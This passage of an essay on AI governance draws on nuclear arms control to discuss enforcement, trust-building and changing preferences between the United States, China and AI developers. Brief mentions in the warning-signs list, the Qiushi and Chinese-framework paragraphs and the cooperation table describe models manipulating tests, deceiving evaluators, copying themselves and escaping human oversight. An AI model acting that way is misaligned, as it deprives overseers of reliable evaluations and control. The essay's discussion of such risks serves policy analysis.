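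The parties moved in stages. Iran dismantled equipment, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor core with concrete. The main sanctions ended only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed these steps in January 2016. Other restrictions were due to expire between 2020 and the 2030s. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb had risen from two or three months to about a year.

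The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Any remaining party to the deal could tell the UN Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, and Russia and China couldn't veto the sanctions because they would return without a vote.

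The United States was the first party to leave the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and didn't cover missiles. The inspections had worked, but they couldn't stop a party from leaving, and Iran had no snapback to use against Washington. European governments set up a company to help Iran trade despite the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

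Iran kept to the limits for another year and then dropped them one at a time, about every 60 days at first. It exceeded the stockpile limit, then the enrichment limit, and later resumed enrichment at an underground site. Iranian officials called these steps reversible and offered to undo them if sanctions relief returned. This was a proportionate suspension of Iran's own limits, but it didn't bring the United States back. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. It also reduced inspectors' access that year and removed many of their cameras in 2022.

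The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had that right but hesitated for years to use it. The snapback could only restore all the sanctions at once, and Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to abandon its commitments, which made the snapback a poor response to a series of small breaches.

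In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. On 28 August the three European governments triggered the snapback, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The Council voted down proposals to continue or extend the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

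The snapback restored the legal ban on enrichment, an arms embargo, missile restrictions and asset freezes. No veto stopped it, so the mechanism worked as its designers intended. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and because American sanctions had been in force since 2018, the UN measures added less pressure than they would have in 2016.

The snapback also could not restore the nuclear limits. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards the inspectors could not confirm where that uranium was. Iranian engineers kept what they had learned from years of running better centrifuges, and the IAEA could not fill the gaps in its records.

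A snapback for AI would have the same weakness. It could quickly end chip sales or shared access to a model, because each side can stop providing those, but it couldn't make a rival forget a training method or give up a successor model it had already built. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would make the threat more believable, and a snapback right that doesn't expire would avoid a rush to use it before a deadline. Neither change would help much if the strongest party decided to leave the agreement.

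### A treaty or a threat of sabotage

Two proposals from 2025 take opposite approaches to enforcement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies on heavy inspection, while *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on each side's power to damage the other's projects.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with both on the council that runs it. The coalition would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new training runs as large as some that companies had already completed by early 2025.

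Inspectors would monitor every group of more than sixteen H100s or their equivalent. At half its theoretical top speed, a group of sixteen would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A party could therefore easily break the monitoring rules with small groups of chips, but would struggle to train a large model on them in secret. The agreement also largely avoids the hardest claims in the table, since inspectors need to distinguish training from ordinary use but don't have to ask who is using a model or why.

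The limit on training isn't enough alone, because better methods produce stronger models from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is the plan's most serious weakness, because research can consist of a few people and a small file, which makes it far harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Trying to monitor it could also give governments dangerous power over scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and they see no political will for it at present. They suggest introducing it in stages.

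Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals already deter one another to some extent, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, others can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat of these responses should deter states from trying. To make deterrence more stable, they recommend that states agree on what would provoke each kind of attack and build data centres away from cities.

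This needs no treaty, but a state would have to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it, without mistaking ordinary work for one. Suppose 5 per cent of large projects are such bids, and spies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, 45 alarms would be correct and 95 false. If the state attacked after every alarm, about two thirds of its attacks would hit projects that posed no such threat. A state that waited for better evidence might attack too late.

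Sabotage can also destroy the means of monitoring the other side. The strikes on Iran damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. Similarly, an attack on a known data centre might lead the victim to move its best AI model to a hidden site. And because each state would judge the evidence for itself, a company's unusually large order of chips could start a conflict between nuclear powers. Deterrence may discourage the most reckless projects, but it can't manage the routine, step-by-step widening of access to a model.

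### Agreed warning signs and brakes

Wagman proposes something more modest than the treaty and less dangerous than sabotage. The United States and China will not agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither gains from a system that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps to cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman would have them agree in advance on signs that such a capability is approaching, and on which development steps each would slow or pause when the signs appear. The possible signs include:

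- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or cyber skills
- an unusual increase in the use of AI chips
- ways of working that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The limits would take effect before the danger arrived, and only if safeguards were falling behind. This suits a staged limit well, because a warning sign could stop a model from moving to the next stage without requiring the parties to agree on a permanent pace for the whole field. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Detection has to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

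Weaker evidence can also justify a mild brake. Two thirds of the alarms in the last example would still be false, but each would lead to a pause of a few weeks instead of an attack. Suppose an unnecessary pause does a developer 1 unit of harm and an unchecked bid for dominance would do 100. Responding to all 140 alarms then causes 95 units of harm through needless pauses and prevents up to 4,500. This assumes that both sides pause, but a state that thinks its rival is ignoring the alarms will soon ignore them too.

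Wagman (2026) had already suggested in May that AI governance draw on the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. She had chaired its group on risk. Its members send experts to assess one another's laws and banks, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries with more suspicion, so a poor assessment has consequences even without a court. However, the Task Force has never listed the United States or China, and the method works best on countries that depend on foreign banks. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a bank's suspicion would be a refusal to sell chips or computing time. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so it would have to offer to relax those restrictions before it could threaten to restore them.

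Some warning signs are also easier for outsiders to see than others. The share of research that AI does by itself is probably the most informative, but only the developer knows it, and each company can define it differently. Large increases in chip use are less informative but much easier to detect, so a first agreement between states would probably have to rely on those.

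## Can parties that start out distrustful build enough trust?

If only a developer knows how much of its research AI is doing, everyone else has to decide whether to believe the figure it reports. Inspections reduce the need for trust but don't yet remove it. In the earlier assurance game, restraint was worthwhile for each side only if its trust in the other was at least one half. Two parties whose trust in each other starts at one third will therefore race, even if both would have kept the limit, unless one can change the other's mind.

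### Gestures that a cheat would not make

According to the political scientist Andrew Kydd, a gesture raises trust between rivals only if an untrustworthy party would be less willing to make it. Passing up a real opportunity to exploit the other side can meet this condition, because a cheat gives up more by doing so than a trustworthy party would, but a bare promise of restraint does not.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains his model with a two-round game. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. If neither cooperates, each gets 0. A player who cooperates alone gets −1. A "benign" player gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a "hostile" player, those two payoffs are reversed. Players know their own type but not their partner's, and the first round can be worth more or less than the second.

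Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and treats cooperation in the first round as proof that the other is benign. The table gives a player's expected total over the two rounds.

| First-round stakes, relative to the second | Hostile player cheats at once | Hostile player pretends, then cheats | Benign player cooperates | Benign player holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
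| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

At stakes of 0.2, a hostile player pretends to be friendly until there is more to gain by cheating. At stakes of 3, even a benign player is too afraid to cooperate. At stakes of 1, only benign players cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

With these payoffs, if trust t is below one half, the signal works when the first round is worth between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as much as the second. If trust is one third, that range is two thirds to 2. Kydd concludes that benign parties can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at the start. But if trust is one tenth, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25, and governments can't measure stakes or beliefs that precisely.

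Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for small sums in a Purdue University laboratory. They varied the first-round stakes and told the players how likely their partners were to be benign. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts. Hostile players made more than 40 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but only about 15 per cent when it was worth twice as much as the second.

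Trust was still much harder to build than the model implies. When players began with a trust of one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd's mechanism helped, but most pairs that started out suspicious stayed suspicious. Unlike the students, governments can talk to each other, but they also have far more to lose.

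### Why an expensive gesture can prove nothing

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. The prospect of such an advantage makes reassurance harder, because a hostile American government would lose almost nothing by behaving like a benign one until it had the advantage. In Kydd's model, if the advantage is worth a hundred times anything at stake today, a hostile party will pretend to be benign unless the other side thinks the chance that it is trustworthy is below half of one per cent.

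Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when a party pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a military base to show commitment to an ally |
| Instalment | Later | None | Maintaining that base |
| Tying hands | Later, after a breach | The party pays nothing | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
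| Reducible | Now | The party gets its payment back | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

Sunk costs are poor evidence that a party will show restraint. If being trusted is worth 5 to a party that will keep its word and 20 to one that will exploit the trust, both will pay any up-front cost below 5. Paying such a cost therefore doesn't show which kind a party is. Only the exploiter will pay between 5 and 20, so a payment in that range should make rivals more suspicious. Paying in instalments has the same weakness, because the exploiter owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

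A forfeit instead makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose a party loses 25 if it breaks its promise, and an exploiter that keeps the promise gets 5, like anyone else. An exploiter that cheated would end up with 20 − 25 = −5, so it keeps the promise. Both kinds of party will accept these terms, so rivals still learn nothing about intentions, but they can expect the promise to be kept, which is enough for trust.

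The forfeit must also be collectable. If the exploiter expects to lose the 25 with probability q, cheating is worth 20 − 25q, which is 5 or less only if q is at least 60 per cent. A public pledge may not make the loss that likely. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other states might by then be too weak to punish a dominant America.

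### Deposits, locks and changes of heart

An escrow, in which an independent third party holds the assets, makes the loss from breaking a promise less dependent on public opinion. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Because the chips would remain useful, they could stay there indefinitely, whereas a cash deposit would have to be returned at some point, and a party that meant to exploit the deal could wait until then to break its promise.

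Setting the amount is difficult because a deposit that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so an aggressor would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

Intentions can change too. Suppose a rival rates the harm from war at 10 and the harm from domination by the United States at 100. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the rival will prefer war now if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that a restrained America will later exploit its advantage. If that chance is 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the fourth year. Appointing officials with a record of restraint helps only while they stay in office and keep the same views. A large enough forfeit would deter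 any leader who wanted to exploit the advantage, including one who came to power later.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the ability to break a promise. For example, AI systems might be unable to design a decisive weapon, or might refuse to do so. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that developers had no secret unrestricted models. Harmless-looking research could also lead to a weapon, and a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor. Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack would face a related problem, because either side might try to fool their sensors.

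Less ambitious measures might still be enough to prevent a war. If a rival sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America will get one if so, and a 40 per cent chance that America would abuse it if it does, the combined risk is 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the rival would fight. Lowering only the last figure to 30 per cent reduces the risk to 9 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest several ways to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that models follow and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording would matter, since one earlier bill on war powers covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week, which might exclude a quick attack by machines.

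Such measures are more realistic than foreign escrow, which Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept today. But they could backfire if new rules for AI weapons led rivals to conclude that those weapons were close.

### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's test

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without a treaty. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes how it works:

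- One side announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a small step that the other will notice but that doesn't endanger its own security.
- It invites a response without demanding a particular one, since a tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive.
- If nothing happens, it continues with more small steps. If the rival responds, it tries a somewhat larger one.
- It answers a hostile act firmly, but not so harshly that progress becomes impossible.

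Kydd's model suggests that this plan has a weakness, because a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough for an untrustworthy party to copy, as many hostile players did in the experiment at the lowest stakes. Sarah Bidgood, who favours using GRIT between the United States and Russia, notes the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a party will stay trustworthy when the stakes and the temptation to cheat increase. Osgood's later writing put more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defected.

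President Kennedy tried something close to Osgood's plan on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University, he called for a new approach to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. The Soviet authorities stopped jamming Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and printed the full text in their main newspapers. The two governments agreed on a crisis hotline ten days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

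In the following months, each side announced that it would make less material for nuclear weapons, spend less on its armed forces and pull back some troops in Central Europe. They consulted informally beforehand but didn't negotiate the details or verify the results. By the autumn the exchange had begun to stall, partly because its speed worried America's allies.

The treaty is weaker evidence for GRIT than it seems, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had moved first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, he dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962 and later accepted an American and British proposal for high-level talks. Kennedy announced those talks in his speech. Both sides also had other reasons to sign. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute, points to worldwide anxiety about radioactive fallout.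 The treaty also deepened the split between the Soviet Union and China, and many scholars believe Kennedy wanted it partly for that purpose. Wang (2020) argues instead that Kennedy was more interested in exploiting the split than in deepening it.

Kennedy's speech probably sped up a deal that was already possible. The later cutbacks were modest, but they are better evidence that unilateral steps can draw a response. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and the Soviet Union made similarly large cuts. But it was collapsing and had its own reasons to make them.

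Rivals don't always reciprocate unilateral steps. The Biden administration pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and scores of countries joined the pledge, but by June 2023 neither Russia nor China had. By then the administration had also promised that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. China made a similar statement only in November 2024, which at least fits Osgood's advice to persist.

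### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985 and stopped nuclear testing that August. The halt lasted until early 1987, but it persuaded few people in Washington, and the United States continued to test. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

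The contrast supports Kydd's theory. A hostile Soviet leader could have paused testing and resumed it later without losing much. Withdrawing tanks from Eastern Europe made it harder to attack the West, so a leader planning an attack would have been far less willing to do it. Kydd himself interprets Gorbachev's steps as moves an expansionist would not have made.

The historian Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, doubts that the two countries would have given up the missiles if Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* describes accepting inspections as an act of trust, because they left each side exposed. Gorbachev had already changed his mind about the United States, influenced by his advisers and a growing awareness that mutual fear was driving the conflict. On this account, some trust had to come before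 verification.

Gorbachev may also have had to withdraw forces because the Soviet Union was struggling to pay for its army. If so, the withdrawals were weaker evidence of his character. They still reassured the West, because a Soviet army with fewer tanks near the border was less dangerous whatever the reason for moving them.

Few gestures in AI are as easy to interpret as a tank withdrawal, where a rival can count the tanks as they leave. A developer that announces a pause may still be improving its methods. The closest equivalent to withdrawing tanks would be a physical concession, such as moving AI chips to a site that both sides can watch.

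### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi held summits in May and September 2026 and met again in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises. China's one-page summary gave few details, and none of these measures limits deployment. Trump ruled out a slowdown, claiming that the United States was at least a year ahead and adding, "I'm not looking to open it up."

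After the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

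Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not mention the military agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. They would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

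The agreement extends the 2024 pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which Xi made at his last meeting with President Biden (KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). Both agreements are worthwhile because an autonomous attack could start a war that neither side wants. But they are weak signals, because a government that means to win the AI race can agree to them without slowing down.

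Chris McGuire, an analyst and one of the American sceptics, thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. If he is right, Washington should give Chinese declarations little weight, but it could still use forfeits and checks, which don't depend on good faith. His view is hard to disprove through talks alone, because sceptics can dismiss any friendly gesture as a trick. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that this kind of misreading often stops states with compatible aims from cooperating, and that leaders may encourage distrust for domestic reasons.

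Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. Chinese state media had already described the American call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, and Xi complained to Biden in 2024 about limits on technology exports. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those limits again, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On the American side, Trump said in September that China wanted "to stop our progress".

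Beijing can't learn anything about American motives from a proposal that slows China more than the United States, since a government interested only in containment would make the same offer. To show more than that, the offer would have to put some of the American lead at risk. Washington could delay the internal use of one frontier model for 30 days, let Chinese experts see evidence of the delay and invite Beijing to choose its own response. A government with a one-year lead could accept that risk. But a Chinese official might reasonably ask what other models American companies were using during the delay.

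### Steps that suit each relationship

Developers can probably build trust most easily. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI matched the same day, resembled an opening move in Osgood's plan. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a stronger signal, because a company that put winning above everything else would be reluctant to give up that much of a short lead. However, neither step obliges Anthropic to do the same again.

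A deposit that a developer would lose for skipping a stage could help build trust, and it could be smaller than one meant to prevent world domination. If skipping a stage would earn the developer an extra $2 billion, a $3 billion deposit would deter it if the chance of losing the deposit was at least two thirds. American courts could enforce the terms. A company might promise its customers, instead of its competitors, that it won't skip stages, which could reduce the risk under competition law.

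An AI company often needs more reassurance than the government does, because only the government can use compulsion. After the Fable 5 shutdown, officials could limit their own discretion by publishing the conditions for a recall and promising compensation if a court found the recall unjustified. Companies could show good faith by promptly reporting flaws in their own models, which a company with much to hide would avoid doing. They will do this only if an honest report doesn't usually lead to a ban.

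Building trust is hardest for states. The incident channel could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, and repeated use would show whether each side answers promptly and truthfully. But using the channel is too small a test to show how either side would behave if it had a decisive advantage. Large deposits would address that problem directly, but neither government is likely to let another country hold its most valuable chips.

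### Research that rivals could share

Technical cooperation is a more practical starting point for the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries. But sharing some safety research is risky because it can make AI more capable in general, help one rival catch up, reveal secrets or let a partner plant a hidden weakness. The paper assesses four areas of safety research for these risks.

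| Area | Possible joint work | A risk to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting weights | Governments bend the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The cluster also helps someone build dangerous systems |
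| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Methods for testing a model's limits also improve its performance |

They judge verification and protocols the easier areas. Agreeing on what counts as an incident, for example, mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Verification research needs more care, because work on chips could expose details of existing hardware. Partners could publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a hidden weakness harder to keep secret. Evaluations vary more in risk. Two countries could safely compare tests for false or biased answers, but tests of hacking ability might reveal which weaknesses each country knows about.

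The Cold War has precedents for both kinds of sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither launched a weapon by accident. A method that reliably stops an AI system from copying itself without permission might be worth sharing for the same reason. The two countries later jointly tested ways of checking nuclear explosions, which helped them make progress on arms control.

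Joint research mainly helps by producing monitoring equipment that both governments trust, so that neither has to rely as heavily on the other's word. Taking part is not strong evidence of good intentions, since a government that planned to cheat could also join and learn from the research.

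## Can changed preferences make limits acceptable?

Trust helps only a party that would rather keep a limit than break it. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a limit only if the danger, the rewards or its own aims changed. These changes have different causes, and different events can reverse them, though people often call them all changes of preference.

### Beliefs, payoffs and values

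Suppose a developer would earn 5 by launching a model while its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. The launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer 10 and the public another 40. The developer counts only its own losses, so it values launching alone at 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. That is more than the 3 it would earn if both held back, so it launches. Any one of the changes below would make it prefer the limit.

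| What changes | Example | Value of launching alone | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | New tests put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent | 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2 | Evidence that the model is safer |
| Payoffs | A law imposes a fine of 2 for an early launch | 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = 2 | Repeal of the law |
| Values | The company counts the public's losses at half the weight of its own | 5 − 0.1 × (10 + 0.5 × 40) = 2 | A chief executive with other values |

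After new tests or a fine, the company would still want what it wanted before, which is to make money. Its preferences change in the strict sense only if it starts to care about the public's losses. An outsider who sees it hold back may not be able to tell whether its preferences have changed until circumstances do. If the chance of an accident fell back to 10 per cent and the government repealed the fine, the company would keep the limit only if it had come to care about those losses.

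Amodei's call to slow down is an example of changed beliefs. He came to believe the danger was much closer, but he still wanted the United States to stay ahead.

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999), a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, gives an example of each of the other changes from the Vietnam War. In 1969 President Nixon's advisers planned a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests. Tannenwald concludes that he probably didn't think nuclear weapons were wrong, but that the protests had made using them more politically damaging. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under the two previous presidents, had privately advised both never to use nuclear weapons first. He later said that using them in Vietnam was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable",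 and the moral part of that objection didn't depend on the protests.

### Did ideas restrain the nuclear powers?

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy ideas. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders formed their expectations partly from the experts' theories and models. What changed was mostly leaders' beliefs. An American president could conclude that an unrestrained arms race was dangerous without caring more about Soviet citizens. Governments thinking about superintelligence must also rely on theories about a disaster that has never happened.

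Public protest also changed the payoffs for two US presidents, without requiring them to share the protesters' values. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but did not at first favour a halt to nuclear tests. Protests over radioactive fallout helped to put a halt on his agenda. In the 1980s, a mass campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals led the Reagan administration to start talks earlier than it had intended.

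Scholars disagree more about the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. In the late 1970s, West European Social Democrats and peace researchers developed the idea of "common security": neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless the other felt safe too. The idea reached Moscow partly through the Palme commission, an international group of senior political figures whose Soviet member, Georgy Arbatov, later advised Gorbachev. In 1986 Gorbachev promised a military policy that would "give nobody grounds for fear, even imagined ones". He called his views "close or identical" to those of the European Social Democrats, and his 1988 troop cuts followed the same thinking.

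Much of this, too, was a change of belief. Gorbachev still wanted the Soviet Union to be secure, but he had concluded that frightening the West made his country less secure. His values may also have changed, since he opened up political life at home, which arms control did not require.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic pressure did far more to shape Soviet policy than scholars had thought. Changes in global production were making Soviet isolation and rivalry with the West harder to afford. But economic strain alone doesn't explain which way policy changed. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced similar economic conditions, yet under them the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and built nuclear weapons faster. Most likely, strain forced Soviet leaders to look for a new policy, and ideas helped determine which one they chose.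 Arguments for restraint in AI may likewise have their best chance when the race has become hard to afford.

The nuclear taboo is the best evidence that values can change. Tannenwald defines it as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not merely a record of non-use. In 1953, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw this belief as an obstacle to using atomic bombs in Korea and wanted the government to "dissipate" it. By 1965, a weapons physicist could not interest State Department planners even in a nuclear device that would have had only conventional effects on its target. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff reportedly dismissed nuclear use, saying "we just don't do things like that".

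Interests also help explain this record. American leaders feared that nuclear strikes on Vietnam would bring China into the war, and they didn't need nuclear weapons to defeat Iraq. In a later article, Tannenwald acknowledges that someone who explains everything by self-interest could call the taboo a sensible convention about weapons that nobody can defend against. Public support for the taboo may also be shallow. *Atomic Aversion* found in a survey experiment that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it largely by its military usefulness. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, and the officials' words support that claim.

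A taboo can also distract from other dangers. In the Gulf War, the United States avoided nuclear weapons but destroyed power and water systems, which indirectly led to many civilian deaths. If people came to see releasing a dangerous AI model publicly as shameful but ignored its internal use, developers might respect the taboo and still race in private.

### What changed about AI in 2026?

American polls show widespread fear of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 64 per cent of adults thought development was too fast and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*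 (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Some of this fear is new. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. But the wish for slower development dates back to at least 2023, when 72 per cent of voters wanted it in a survey described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The fall from 72 to 64 per cent doesn't show that this wish has weakened, because the questions were different.

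The polls are better evidence of changed beliefs than of changed values. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between these aims. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Many people apparently want both safety and a lead over China, but would choose safety if they had to give up one.

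National policy on the pace of AI has not followed public opinion. President Trump still opposes a slowdown, although 67 per cent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, so politicians may see little reward for taking it up. Local opposition to data centres may have more effect. Birnbaum reports that 65 per cent of Americans oppose building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Such opposition could slow AI by making it more expensive to build, whatever voters believe about losing control of it.

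The clearest sign of changed beliefs in China is an essay published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Qiushi is written mainly for party members, so the essay is probably not just a message to foreigners. But the essay doesn't show that Beijing cares less about catching up with the United States.

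Chinese policy has moved a little. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a national safety framework now lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access. China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, but the promise doesn't yet commit any developer to wait.

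Developers call for a slowdown partly out of sincere fear and partly for strategic reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some of their own work, which makes it plausible that their leaders believe in the danger. Zhao doubts that money alone explains their position, because financial pressure can push a company either to release products sooner or to postpone training. But Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined other AI billionaires in spending tens of millions of dollars to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation before he co-wrote the company's November call for limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, but until he spends comparable sums on getting limits passed, rivals have reason to treat the call as partly strategic.

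### AI systems that refuse to break an agreement

Developers might also shape the preferences of the AI systems that do the work. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that a law-following AI agent would refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the person or company it works for. The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, such as employees, who must obey the law whatever their employer orders. Otherwise an employer could profit from a crime by having someone else commit it.

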